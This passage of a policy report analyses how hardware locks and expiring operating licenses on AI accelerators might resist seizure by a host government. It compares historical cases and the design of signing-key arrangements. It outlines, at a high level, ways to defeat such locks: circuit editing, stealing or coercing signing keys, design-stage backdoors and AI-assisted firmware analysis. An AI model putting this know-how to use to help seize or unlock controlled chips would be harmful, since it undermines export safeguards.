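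Embedded off-switches are best designed to resist attacks that alter the circuit. Suppose the host had to alter all 10,000 blocks on a chip and needed only one minute for each. That would take 167 hours per chip, and 100,000 chips would occupy more than 8,000 people for a year. If each alteration succeeded 99.99 percent of the time and any failure ruined the chip, only about 37 percent of chips would survive.

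Petrie adds that the features on the newest chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing equipment can resolve. A state might have better equipment but would need a lot of it. The calculation also assumes that the host can't find a shortcut, such as a signal that all the blocks depend on.

A backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing would avoid this repetition. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips, because one change could affect an entire production run. A Gulf government that buys Nvidia's chips but doesn't help make them seems unlikely to manage it. The threat would matter more for the shared version of flexHEG, which rival states might help design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a participant could introduce a subtle weakness that would be very hard to find. A host that helped design the lock would therefore have an opportunity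 to sabotage it in advance.

### Obtaining the issuer's key

Every design fails if the host obtains the private key that signs operating licenses. The host could then sign its own licenses without any laboratory work on the chips, and the cost would be about the same however many chips it had.

The chipmaker's firmware-signing key would be almost as useful against a firmware lock, because the host could use it to sign firmware without the license check. The host could also bribe or coerce an employee into signing that firmware or introducing a hidden flaw. Employees who live or have family in the host country would be especially easy to pressure.

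After a seizure, the issuer couldn't repair the damage by changing keys. Nobody can replace a key wired into an embedded off-switch. In Petrie's earlier design, a firmware update could replace the key, but the host would refuse the update. Using separate keys for each batch of chips, or requiring several organizations to sign each license, would limit the loss. But both depend on how the issuer runs its operations, which the chip's defenses can't improve.

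### Salvaging memory and other parts

Even if the AI chips stayed disabled, the host would still have the building, its power and cooling equipment, and ordinary processors, storage drives and network equipment that it could reuse. Data or AI models that the previous operator had left unencrypted might be worth more than any of these.

The accelerators' memory would also be valuable. Petrie and Aarne describe it as difficult to manufacture and important to every leading AI chip. But in a modern accelerator the memory sits next to the main processor in a single package, so it would be hard to remove undamaged. The host would also need another processor that could use it.

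If the lock relies on a guarantee processor retrofitted on a network card, a host trying to salvage the chips might get around it by replacing that card with an ordinary one. O'Gara and colleagues point to reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers, which suggests that people will rebuild hardware on a commercial scale when chips are scarce. They recommend pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of the others and won't work in an unfamiliar combination. Pairing would make retrofits harder to remove, but it would also complicate ordinary repairs.

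Changing the network card or server wouldn't affect a lock built into the main processor. But with any of the designs, the host could still use the parts that don't depend on the lock, so it would always gain something from seizure.

### What favors the host

The host can keep trying after a failed attempt, because nobody can force it to stop. It can change its laws so that the people doing the work don't face prosecution at home. It can also hire foreign specialists or send sample chips to a friendly government with better laboratories.

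O'Gara and colleagues note that equipment for examining and modifying chips is also becoming cheaper, partly because manufacturers need the same methods to find faults in their own products. Newer techniques for extracting information use machine learning to overcome established defenses.

AI systems can now find serious flaws in software with little human help. A host could use them to examine the chip's firmware, and could run them on the seized accelerators until the licenses expired. Makers can use the same systems to find and fix flaws before they sell a chip. After a seizure, however, the firmware no longer changes, while the systems searching it keep improving. A lock that resists every attack known in 2026 might therefore fail in 2028 because of a flaw it always had.

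### What favors the lock

The seized chips would lose value while the host looked for a bypass. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an accelerator has a useful life of about three years, so a bypass that took 18 months to find would use up half of it. Epoch AI estimated that the world's installed Nvidia computing power was growing 2.3-fold each year, according to Petrie and Aarne. If that continued, the seized chips' share of the total would fall to 43 percent of its original level after one year, 19 percent after two and 8 percent after three. The delay would therefore leave the host with much less of an advantage over its rivals.

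New chip generations may also fix old flaws, so a host that wanted to repeat the seizure later might need a new bypass. O'Gara and colleagues recommend varying the design as well, so that one bypass works on only some chips. But operators usually build large clusters from thousands of copies of a single model, so varying the design would offer limited protection at those sites.

Modern accelerators are also hard to take apart. Their tiny features, many layers of wiring, and packages that join several pieces of silicon make a security circuit harder to reach without damage. But this complexity also hurts defenders by making a backdoor easier to hide.

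Finally, the host needs many chips to work together. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's training run, and Meta could get replacements. A host cut off by Nvidia would have to set aside some of its own chips as spares, in addition to losing any that its technicians had ruined.

### Disagreement about resistance to states

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, citing work by Petrie and colleagues, describes flexHEG as a design that would resist tampering even by states. But in the technical part of that work, Petrie and Aarne doubt that today's enclosures would stop a state. The two are compatible if the first describes what a finished flexHEG device should achieve, and reading it as a description of existing hardware would be a mistake.

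The sources disagree more substantially about scale. Ansari thinks that attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for very capable states. Petrie and Aarne take the possibility more seriously, saying it depends on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification. The 40-hour example supports their caution. A program with two thousand technicians would be large, but a rich government could afford it if the chips were valuable enough. If each chip took 400 hours and half the attempts failed, Ansari's view would look much stronger, since 20,000 people would need a year to produce 50,000 working chips.

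Sastry and colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". RAND wanted more research into whether such mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's possession.

An independent test could settle much of this. In 2024, CNAS proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips. To test a lock against seizure, testers would need to unlock one chip in a laboratory, then measure how long the next hundred took and how many of them still worked.

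## What happened when other locked equipment was taken

There is no public record of a government seizing AI accelerators that had a lock on them. The nearest cases involve farm machinery, factory equipment, trains, graphics cards and phones. Most of the locks were commercial products meant to stop theft, unauthorized resale or unwanted uses, and none had to withstand prolonged attack by a government's laboratories.

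### Farm machinery from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, troops emptied a John Deere dealership there, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and eventually took 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. Some went to a nearby village and others to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away.

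The thieves could not start the harvesters in Chechnya because someone had locked the machines remotely. Their GPS equipment had also revealed their route as far as a village near Grozny.

CNN relied on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but there is some corroboration. Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer that also had equipment at the dealership, said that its machines had been locked remotely, according to DW. Reports differ on how many of the 27 stopped working. CNN reported that the thieves couldn't use any of the equipment, whereas Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that only some had been disabled.

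The remote shutdown needed a connection. The thieves seem to have left the machines' communications on during the journey, since people in Ukraine could still track the equipment.

By early May, the thieves had held some of the machines for several weeks and had apparently found consultants in Russia to work on a bypass. It is unclear whether the consultants succeeded. Experts cited by DW thought the software could be hacked, and some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's limits on repairs. Even if the bypass failed, CNN's contact expected that the thieves could make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

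### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on advanced chips, including AI accelerators. The biggest buyer of these machines is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Both companies have ways to disable the machines if China invades Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2024). ASML reassured the Dutch government, which ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risk, that it could shut the machines off remotely.

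The people who described the shut-off spoke anonymously, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The claim is plausible because ASML regularly services and updates the machines, but no public evidence shows that anyone has tested the shut-off against an opponent trying to prevent it.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force," in an interview the Taipei Times (2022) also covered. The reason he gave was TSMC's dependence on its suppliers, not a kill switch. As Fortune (2023) summarized the interview, TSMC needs constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software, and an attack would cut it off from them.

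That dependence may protect the machines better than the shut-off does. An invader could block a shutdown command by cutting the network but would still have no supplier of spare parts, and Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without them. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself, so an invader who captured its stock of parts and kept its engineers at work could probably run the machines for a while, though none of these accounts includes an estimate of how long.

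ASML made a similar argument in June 2026, when US officials said they suspected that an EUV machine had reached China and the company denied it. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so ASML considered it close to impossible for anyone to move or run one without its knowledge (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The US government has published no evidence for its suspicion.

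Engineers can learn from a machine even if they can't run it. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that access to an EUV machine could help Chinese engineers understand its components and some of its design choices. It wouldn't give them ASML's suppliers, maintenance skills or experience of making the parts work together. They also cite reports that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by studying older machines. A host could study locked accelerators in the same way, but to copy them it would need a factory as advanced as TSMC's.

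Accelerators depend on their maker much less than EUV machines do. They need electricity, cooling and occasional replacements, but not visits from Nvidia technicians. A host cut off from Nvidia would lose chips gradually as they failed, while an invader in Taiwan might lose whole production lines.

### Machine tools that shut down when moved

Arms factories use computer-controlled machine tools to cut metal into precise parts for weapons, from mortar shells to cruise missiles. DMG MORI, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, fits its machines with a device that detects when someone has moved them. The company presents the device as an export-control measure, meant to keep its machines from military users after an unauthorized sale or a bankruptcy.

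DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes how the company unlocks a machine. Export control staff register the GPS coordinates of the approved site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading on site and confirms that it matches the registered coordinates. If someone has moved the machine without permission, it stays off.

The sensor is inside the machine, so a holder can't defeat it just by cutting the network. The sensor also affects honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* reports a complaint from a man who owned his Mori Seiki milling machine outright and found that moving it would shut it down until the manufacturer supplied an unlock code.

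Such locks have not kept foreign machine tools out of Russian arms factories. By 29 April 2026, a public database run by Ukraine's military intelligence service listed 1,635 machine tools from 444 foreign companies at 218 Russian plants, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. These figures don't show how many of the machines ever had a relocation lock.

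Many of the machine tools that reached Russia probably had no lock. DMG MORI made the lock standard worldwide only on 1 January 2024 and says it cannot track older machines without one, according to Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia's Defense Industry*. Russian buyers can get older machines secondhand. In *War Machine* (2024), C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies conflict and security, traced new and used machine tools to Russia through brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 the investigative outlet VSquare found that Turkish intermediaries could still supply a Russian military subcontractor with a machine made in Poland, where DMG MORI has a large factory.

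Dealers who supply Russian factories have reportedly asked manufacturers whether a machine has location tracking before buying it, and turned down orders when it did. At least one Russian company has offered to disable the tracking for a fee, but it may not be able to unlock current models, and it would have to repeat the work on each machine. The dealers' caution is stronger evidence that the lock hinders them, although they mostly respond by seeking machines without one.

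A relocation lock would do even less about a factory seized where it stands. DMG MORI had its own plant in the Russian city of Ulyanovsk. After withdrawing from Russia, the company stopped production there and mothballed the plant to keep its technology from the Russian government, leaving three employees to look after it. If the government had taken the plant and used the machines in place, a movement sensor would not have triggered. Likewise, a location-triggered lock would not disable seized accelerators that stay in their data center.

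### The Polish trains

The maintenance company SPS won a contract to service 11 Impuls trains that the Polish manufacturer Newag had built for Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator. Several of the trains then stopped working for no obvious reason, and SPS's mechanics and electricians couldn't get them running. The railway's six longest trains were out of service, so it had to cut its timetable and run shorter, overcrowded replacements. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 a day for a train stuck in its workshop, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*.

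Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the trains' 20,000 pages of instructions didn't mention one. Someone at SPS eventually searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group known for winning hacking competitions.

Three of its members analyzed the trains' software and got the trains running again after two months, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Even working full time, the three would have spent only about six person-months. They concluded that the manufacturer's software contained deliberate locks.

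Newag disputed this and blamed interference with the safety system. But Railway Supply reported that similar trains in another region had begun to fail before anyone sent them for repair, which makes it harder to blame the repair company.

The locks were in the trains' own software, so SPS couldn't have escaped them by cutting a connection. Once the specialists had found the locks, the railway regained full use of its trains. In that respect the bypass was complete, unlike selling a stolen harvester for parts.

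Two months is a short time, but the designers had probably relied on nobody looking for the locks, and there is no indication that they expected expert analysis. An accelerator with secure boot would be harder to study and alter. However, SPS was a repair company with a contract to fulfill, and a government could assign hundreds of people to the same task. Newag has since demanded nearly six million złoty (about €1.4 million) in compensation from SPS and the hackers, which might discourage another repair company but not a state.

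### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate, a limit that roughly halved a card's speed when it mined Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on GPUs. The cards still ran games at full speed.

Nvidia accidentally undid the first version when it released a driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) without the limit. It then released a revised version, and in May 2021 it extended the limit to most of its range at the time.

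The mining-software company NiceHash recovered about 70 percent of full mining speed that August. On 7 May 2022 it announced that it had fully unlocked most of the affected cards, and a Polish testing site confirmed this, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) also reported the announcement. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that a full bypass took a year.

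Two models released in 2022 had a newer version of the limit, and NiceHash soon recovered 90 percent of their speed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Nvidia removed the limit that October without mentioning it in the new driver's release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock.

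Once NiceHash had worked out the bypass, anyone with a supported card could download it. The owners had bought their cards legally and could take as long as they liked to unlock them. The limit worked offline, so disconnecting a card from the internet would not have removed it.

Even so, the limit cost miners something. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, 16 months after Nvidia extended the limit. Suppose a miner bought a restricted card in May 2021 and ran it at 50 percent of full speed for three months, 70 percent for the next nine and 100 percent for the last four:

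average speed = (3 × 50% + 9 × 70% + 4 × 100%) ÷ 16 ≈ 74%

The miner would have lost about a quarter of the card's potential output, even though NiceHash eventually defeated the limit completely. An imperfect lock could likewise reduce what a host gets from seized accelerators. But a quarter is a modest loss, and miners knew they could sell the cards to gamers afterward.

This case involves the most similar hardware, made by the company whose chips are now going to the Gulf, but it is an imperfect guide to operating licenses. The card had to detect mining without restricting games, and NiceHash could exploit that distinction. As Petrie pointed out, a license check doesn't have to distinguish between workloads. However, a license that stopped the whole chip would give the chip's holder a much stronger reason to break the check.

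### Activation locks on stolen phones

Phones provide the best figures on whether a lock reduces theft. Apple introduced Activation Lock as an opt-in feature in September 2013. It lets owners disable a lost or stolen iPhone remotely, and a thief who erases the phone can't set it up again without the owner's Apple account. Apple made the feature the default in September 2014, and a California law requiring kill switches on smartphones was due to take effect in July 2015, according to PYMNTS.

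In February 2015, officials in New York, San Francisco and London announced large declines in phone crime.

| City | All phones | iPhones |
|---|---|---|
| New York (robberies) | Down 16% | Down 25% |
| San Francisco (robberies) | Down 27% | Down 40% |
| London (smartphone thefts) | Down 40% | No separate figure |

The London figure compares October 2013 with October 2014, according to MacSurfer. Thefts there involving violence or threats fell by 38 percent, and officials estimated that the city had 20,000 fewer victims a year.

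*Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* gives the period for the two American cities as January 2013 to December 2014. Reuters' *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015) places the iPhone declines in the 12 months after Apple introduced Activation Lock. The first period includes eight months before the lock existed, and any decline in those months must have had another cause.

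Robberies may also have been falling for other reasons, such as changes in policing. The table allows a rough check. If iPhones made up half of the phones robbed, robberies of other phones must have fallen by about 7 percent in New York and 14 percent in San Francisco to produce the overall figures. iPhone robberies would then have fallen by 18 and 26 percentage points more than robberies of other phones. But if iPhones made up about two-thirds, robberies of other phones would hardly have changed, and the lock could account for almost the whole decline.

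Comparing iPhones with other phones is also complicated because thieves can switch between them. By June 2014, robberies involving Apple products had fallen by 19 percent in New York and 38 percent in San Francisco, while thefts of Samsung products had risen, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that "criminals have learned to target devices without available kill switches." This is the best evidence that the lock influenced thieves, because a general fall in crime would not explain the rise in Samsung thefts. It also suggests that some thieves changed targets instead of giving up. The comparison would have become less useful as other manufacturers added locks.

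Schneiderman and the other officials who published the figures had campaigned together for kill switches, so they had an interest in showing that the switches worked. The police statistics could still be accurate, but comparing thefts before and after can't separate the lock's effect from everything else that changed. Activation locks probably reduced theft, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much.

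The figures also end in 2014, before thieves and dealers had much time to adapt. Thieves might still sell a locked phone for its screen, camera and other parts, or sell it whole to a dealer who hopes to unlock it later. The early declines therefore can't show how well the lock continued to discourage theft once thieves could more easily find buyers for parts and locked phones.

### How the cases compare with a seized data center

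| Case | Who held the equipment | How long the lock lasted | Did it need a connection? | What the holder still gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol machinery | Russian troops | At least several weeks; later outcome unclear | Yes | Parts to sell |
| EUV machines in Taiwan | TSMC; no invader has taken them | Untested | Yes for the shut-off, no for the need for spare parts | Potentially, technical knowledge |
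| Relocated machine tools | Unauthorized buyers | Unknown | No | Full use of machines without the lock |
| Polish trains | A repair company | Two months after specialists began work | No | Full use of the trains |
| Nvidia mining limit | The cards' owners | Three months to a partial bypass, one year to a full one | No | Reduced mining at first, then full speed |
| Stolen iPhones | Thieves and their buyers | No reliable figure | Yes | Parts, or a locked phone to resell |

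The remote locks worked best where the holder was poorly prepared or needed to connect the equipment anyway. Most buyers have little use for a phone that can never go online, so a thief gains little by keeping a stolen one offline. Seized accelerators can work offline, so the closer comparison is with locks that needed no connection. The two such locks with known outcomes, on the Polish trains and Nvidia's graphics cards, both failed.

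Accelerators have a useful life of about three years, so the host would lose roughly 6 percent of that life to a two-month delay and about a third to a one-year delay. A well-built operating license might take much longer to break than either of these locks, because its designers would expect a determined attack.

The parts of a seized accelerator would probably be harder to sell than those of a stolen phone or tractor. Many people repair phones, so screens sell easily, but few buyers could reuse an accelerator's memory.

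Phone thieves and tractor thieves also want money, and will steal something else if locked goods sell badly. A government might seize a data center to keep its own services running, to deny the chips to a rival or to gain leverage in a dispute. The phone figures are weak evidence of how a lock would affect those motives. A government also has few other data centers to choose from if the one on its territory is locked.

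## Who issues the licenses and how often they are renewed

A government that has seized a data center could keep using the chips without defeating their security if it can get the operating licenses renewed. It could threaten, sue or persuade the issuer. Researchers have written much less about issuing licenses than about the chip. Petrie's 2025 paper on embedded off-switches leaves authorization decisions out of scope, and O'Gara and colleagues call the issuing of licenses primarily a policy question.

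### Who could hold the signing key

CNAS suggested that either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew licenses. The chipmaker would be convenient because it knows its chips and already runs servers that could deliver the licenses. But in the 2024 firmware paper, Petrie argued that chipmakers probably shouldn't make the decisions, because refusing a customer brings bad publicity. A host country could also pressure the chipmaker by canceling orders or detaining its local staff. Petrie proposed that the regulator approve and sign each license and the chipmaker only deliver it.

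American law already gives the US government some control over a private issuer. In December 2024, the Commerce Department clarified that software keys fall under the same export controls as the hardware or software they unlock, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The rule's text includes keys that renew the use of hardware, which would seem to cover operating licenses. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* notes that a renewal can need government permission even if the first key didn't, for instance if Commerce has since added the user to its Entity List of restricted organizations.

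This control may have a gap in the UAE. If keys follow the same export rules as chips, a UAE ministry that can receive chips without an export license can presumably receive key renewals without one too. If such a ministry seized an American tenant's machines, a private issuer might be free to keep renewing the machines' keys until Commerce changed the rule or listed the ministry.

An exporting government that held the key would be harder for a host country to intimidate than a company would be, but buyers might trust it less. CNAS (2024) describes a National Security Agency device that was supposed to increase security but had a built-in back door to private data. A license check doesn't need access to a customer's data, but a foreign buyer would want proof of that.

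Ansari notes that cloud operators can already suspend customers' accounts or restrict their use of accelerators, but that this has no effect on chips at a customer's own site. A foreign operator would be among the first to know about a seizure, but also among the least able to resist the host, which might be holding its technicians. The operator would therefore be more useful for informing the license issuer than for issuing licenses itself.

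*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also considers licenses issued by the government of the country where the chip is meant to run. These would help that government control private users, but it could also seize the chips and keep issuing licenses for them.

| Issuer | Who could make it renew for a host that had seized chips | Who could make it refuse an honest host |
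|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | The host, through local staff, assets and orders | The exporting government, through export law |
| Exporting government | Its own courts, or the host through diplomatic pressure | Its own leaders or legislature |
| Foreign cloud operator | The host, through staff in the building | The operator's home government |
| Host government | Nobody would need to | Nobody outside the country |
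| Five signers, any three of whom can renew | Anyone who can sway three of them | Anyone who can sway three of them |

### Three signatures out of five

A license can require signatures from several parties in two ways. In the simpler one, each of the five parties has its own private key, and the chip stores all five public keys. Petrie and Aarne give code for this check, in which the chip ignores signatures from unknown parties and second signatures from the same party, counts the rest, and accepts the license once the count reaches the required number.

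In threshold signing, the five parties hold shares of a single private key, and the chip checks one ordinary signature. A small example shows how the shares work. Let the key be the number 7, and hide it in a curve whose other two coefficients are random:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The first party receives f(1) = 12, the second f(2) = 23, the third f(3) = 40, the fourth f(4) = 63 and the fifth f(5) = 92. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore the key. For example, the first three parties could compute the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points are not enough, because infinitely many such curves pass through them. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key. They also let three parties produce a signature without assembling the key in one place, so a thief who breaks into a single computer cannot get the key.

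With either method, the required number of signatures determines how easily the group can renew a license and how easily it can block one.

| Rule | Signatures needed to renew, or keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys the group can lose safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose renewing the licenses for chips in Abu Dhabi takes three of five signatures, and the signers are the US Commerce Department, the chipmaker, Japan, the Netherlands and the UAE. After a seizure, the UAE would sign its own renewals and need two more signatures. Commerce would refuse, and could probably use export law to make the chipmaker refuse too, so both Japan and the Netherlands would have to side with the UAE. If Britain held the fifth share instead, the UAE would have to win over all three allies. Giving the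 host a share therefore weakens the lock without making it useless. It also gives the host some protection, because Commerce and the chipmaker could not block renewals unless one more signer refused.

The calculation depends on how independent the signers are. If Washington could also dictate the Dutch decision, it would control three of the five signers and could block renewal by itself. The host would then have no more protection than if the United States held the only key.

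If every license needed the Commerce Department's signature plus any two others, no coalition could renew the licenses on seized chips over American objections. This veto would give the strongest protection against seizure, but it would also let Washington stop the chips on its own. A veto for the UAE would be harmless if the system covered only Emirati chips, because the UAE could use it only to stop its own chips.

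In a system covering several countries, a state with a veto could secretly find a way to bypass licensing on its own chips, then refuse to approve licenses for everyone else's. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the parties, or even a single one, extend an existing authorization. They also suggest accepting a license from any one of several major states, so that chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused. Both ideas protect honest users from abuse, but if one state's approval were enough, a host country that seized chips would need only one willing state to keep them running.

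A party that holds a signing key might prefer to help a friend in secret. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's key in a device that numbers and records everything it signs. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove a party signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not sign would require evidence from every device that holds its key.

### The renewal interval

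An issuer has to choose both how long a license lasts and how often to renew it. If each renewal restores the full term, the time that remains after a seizure is:

time left = license length − time since the last renewal

With 30-day licenses renewed every 7 days, a site has 30 days left just after a renewal and 23 just before the next. A host that seizes the site at a random moment gets 23 to 30 days of use, 26.5 on average. An honest site that loses contact with the issuer has the same amount of time, so it can keep running through any outage of up to 23 days.

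| License length and renewal | Time left to the host | Outage an honest site always survives | Renewals a year for 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, renewed daily | 6 to 7 days | 6 days | 12.8 million |
| 30 days, renewed every 7 days | 23 to 30 days | 23 days | 1.8 million |
| 180 days, renewed monthly | 150 to 180 days | 150 days | 420,000 |

The second and third columns rise together because the chip can't distinguish a seizure from an outage. A host that plans ahead will also send in its police just after a renewal rather than at a random time.

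More frequent renewals can slightly reduce how long a host could run seized chips, without making honest sites more vulnerable to outages. If an issuer wants honest sites to survive a 23-day outage, it needs 30-day licenses with weekly renewals but only 24-day licenses with daily ones. The longest a host could run seized chips then falls from 30 days to 24, but the issuer has to produce seven times as many signatures. Petrie and Aarne note that very frequent renewals burden operators, particularly at sites cut off from the internet for security.

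These figures assume that each renewal tops the allowance up to 30 days, that the chips stay on, and that the meter runs at a fixed rate. In Petrie's designs, however, a license adds to whatever the chip has left. If the issuer sent a full 30-day license every week, the site would gain 23 surplus days each time and have more than three years in reserve after one year. To keep the allowance to 30 days, the issuer would have to send only seven days' worth each week after the first license.

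License and update periods in existing systems and proposals mostly range from a week to three months. By default, NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software lets a virtual machine run at full capability for seven days after it loses contact with its license server, then slows it down. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last long enough ("e.g., days") to restore contact by another route. Aarne and Petrie use three months as an example for flexHEG's compulsory updates, but suggest one month for the first versions, when the maker is likely to need to fix mistakes quickly.

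A license of about 30 days seems the most reasonable of the three for protection against seizure. Six days is a short time to repair a damaged network in a region at war, and 150 days would let a host that seized the chips finish a lot of work before they stopped.

### When something goes wrong

Losing the signing key would be worse than having it stolen, at least for customers. If an attacker destroyed every copy, chips everywhere would use up their allowances and never run again, and a chip with the public key wired into its circuits could not switch to a new one. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends encrypted backups in several countries and hardware security modules, which are devices that sign messages without releasing the key. But each backup gives a host's spies another copy to look for. Splitting the key among five organizations, any three of which can sign together, protects against both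 theft and loss, and partly answers Nvidia's objection that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. However, three organizations must then be reachable and willing at every renewal. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft and weaken the lock very little.

An outage at the issuer would affect every customer at once. If 30-day licenses are renewed weekly, the issuer would have at least 23 days to recover, which should be enough if it has a second signing site. The issuer could also let operators store a spare week's license, but a host that seized the chips could then run them for 30–37 days instead of 23–30.

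War could cut off a host from license renewals even if it has done nothing wrong, which is a realistic worry in the UAE after Iran's attacks. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests satellite links, as well as couriers, for delivering them. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let information into an isolated site but not out. A diode would work for the numbered licenses in Petrie's firmware design, but not by itself for designs that use nonces, because each nonce has to be sent out of the site before a license can be issued.

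In case couriers can't get through either, the issuer could send 180-day licenses when war looks likely. These would keep a loyal host's chips running, but an invader who captured the site could use them for up to six months. A host planning to seize the chips could also exaggerate the danger to get the long licenses first.

Mistaken refusals are likely to be more common than wars. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* lists ordinary reasons its virtual-GPU software might fail to get a license, including a wrong date, a misconfigured file and a lost connection. If one renewal in 10,000 failed for these reasons, a site with 35,000 chips would have three or four failures a week. These failures do little harm when the old license still has 23 days to run and technicians can try again. A wrong entry on a list of seized property would be more serious, because the issuer would refuse every renewal at the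 site.

A right of appeal, with a short extension during the review, is the obvious safeguard, but it would also give more time to a host that had seized a building. That host would appeal too, with documents showing that the transfer was lawful, and a 14-day extension would give it 37 to 44 days instead of 23 to 30.

A court in the exporting country might order the issuer to keep renewing licenses because the host country's company had paid for the chips, or to stop because a creditor had claimed them. Host-country courts could do the same to any signer with an office there. Placing the signers in different countries would keep any single court from controlling three of them. But it would also keep the exporting country's courts and officials from forcing enough signers to refuse renewal after a real seizure.

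The exporting country can change its policy even if the host has done nothing wrong. G42's export privileges, for example, are conditional and could lapse in April 2027, and a later administration could treat the Gulf differently. A contract could list the only permitted grounds for refusing a license, though the exporting government could still override it by law. An irrevocable minimum, like flexHEG's baseline ruleset, would protect the host better, but Petrie and Aarne see no simple way to set it high enough to be worth having without weakening the lock.

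### Expiry by default

With a remote shutdown, the chips keep running until officials in the exporting country agree to send the command. Diplomats might ask for more time, especially if the host had detained company staff. The host could also call the command an attack.

Expiring licenses reverse the default, so the chips stop if officials can't agree to sign a renewal. The host has to ask for the renewal, and the exporter only has to withhold it. The weeks left on the current license also give both sides time to negotiate.

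The exporter avoids having to order a shutoff only if the renewal process is designed to stop on its own. At 1.8 million signatures a year, a computer would have to do the signing, and it would keep renewing seized chips until somebody told it to stop. Each day of hesitation would give the host more time with working chips. One solution is to require the operator's headquarters abroad to confirm, before each batch of renewals, that it still controls the site. If headquarters lost control and sent nothing, renewals would end without a government order. This adds another step that can fail for an honest site, and it works only if the host can't coerce the people who send the confirmation.

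Expiry by default also makes an honest host depend on repeated favorable decisions. Monthly renewal requires 12 a year, weekly renewal 52 and daily renewal 365. The exporter could delay a renewal to get its way on oil prices, Chinese investment or a vote at the United Nations, and blame paperwork. Aarne and Petrie worry that a party to a shared system could similarly extract excessive concessions by refusing to sign.

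Refusing a license, even with good intentions, could hurt a host that had kept every promise. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that regulators could delay licenses broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, so a data center in Riyadh might stop running because of a discovery in California.

Longer licenses weaken both this leverage and the lock. A host on 7-day licenses would have as little as six days to give in or go without its chips, while one on 180-day licenses would have at least five months to negotiate or find other suppliers. Giving the host a share in a three-of-five signing group also helps, because the exporter would need support from other signers to carry out a threat. No signing rule can fully separate the two uses of refusal, because a chip stops when its license expires, whether the dispute is over a seizure or a trade deal.

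## China's summons of Nvidia and Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that someone could track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its GPUs had no kill switch and should never have one.

### The summons of 31 July 2025

The dispute concerned the H20, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia developed for China after the United States tightened its export controls in 2023. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In between, Foster announced his plan to track chips and lock unlicensed ones, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks. By the end of July, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to a Reuters report that DW cited.

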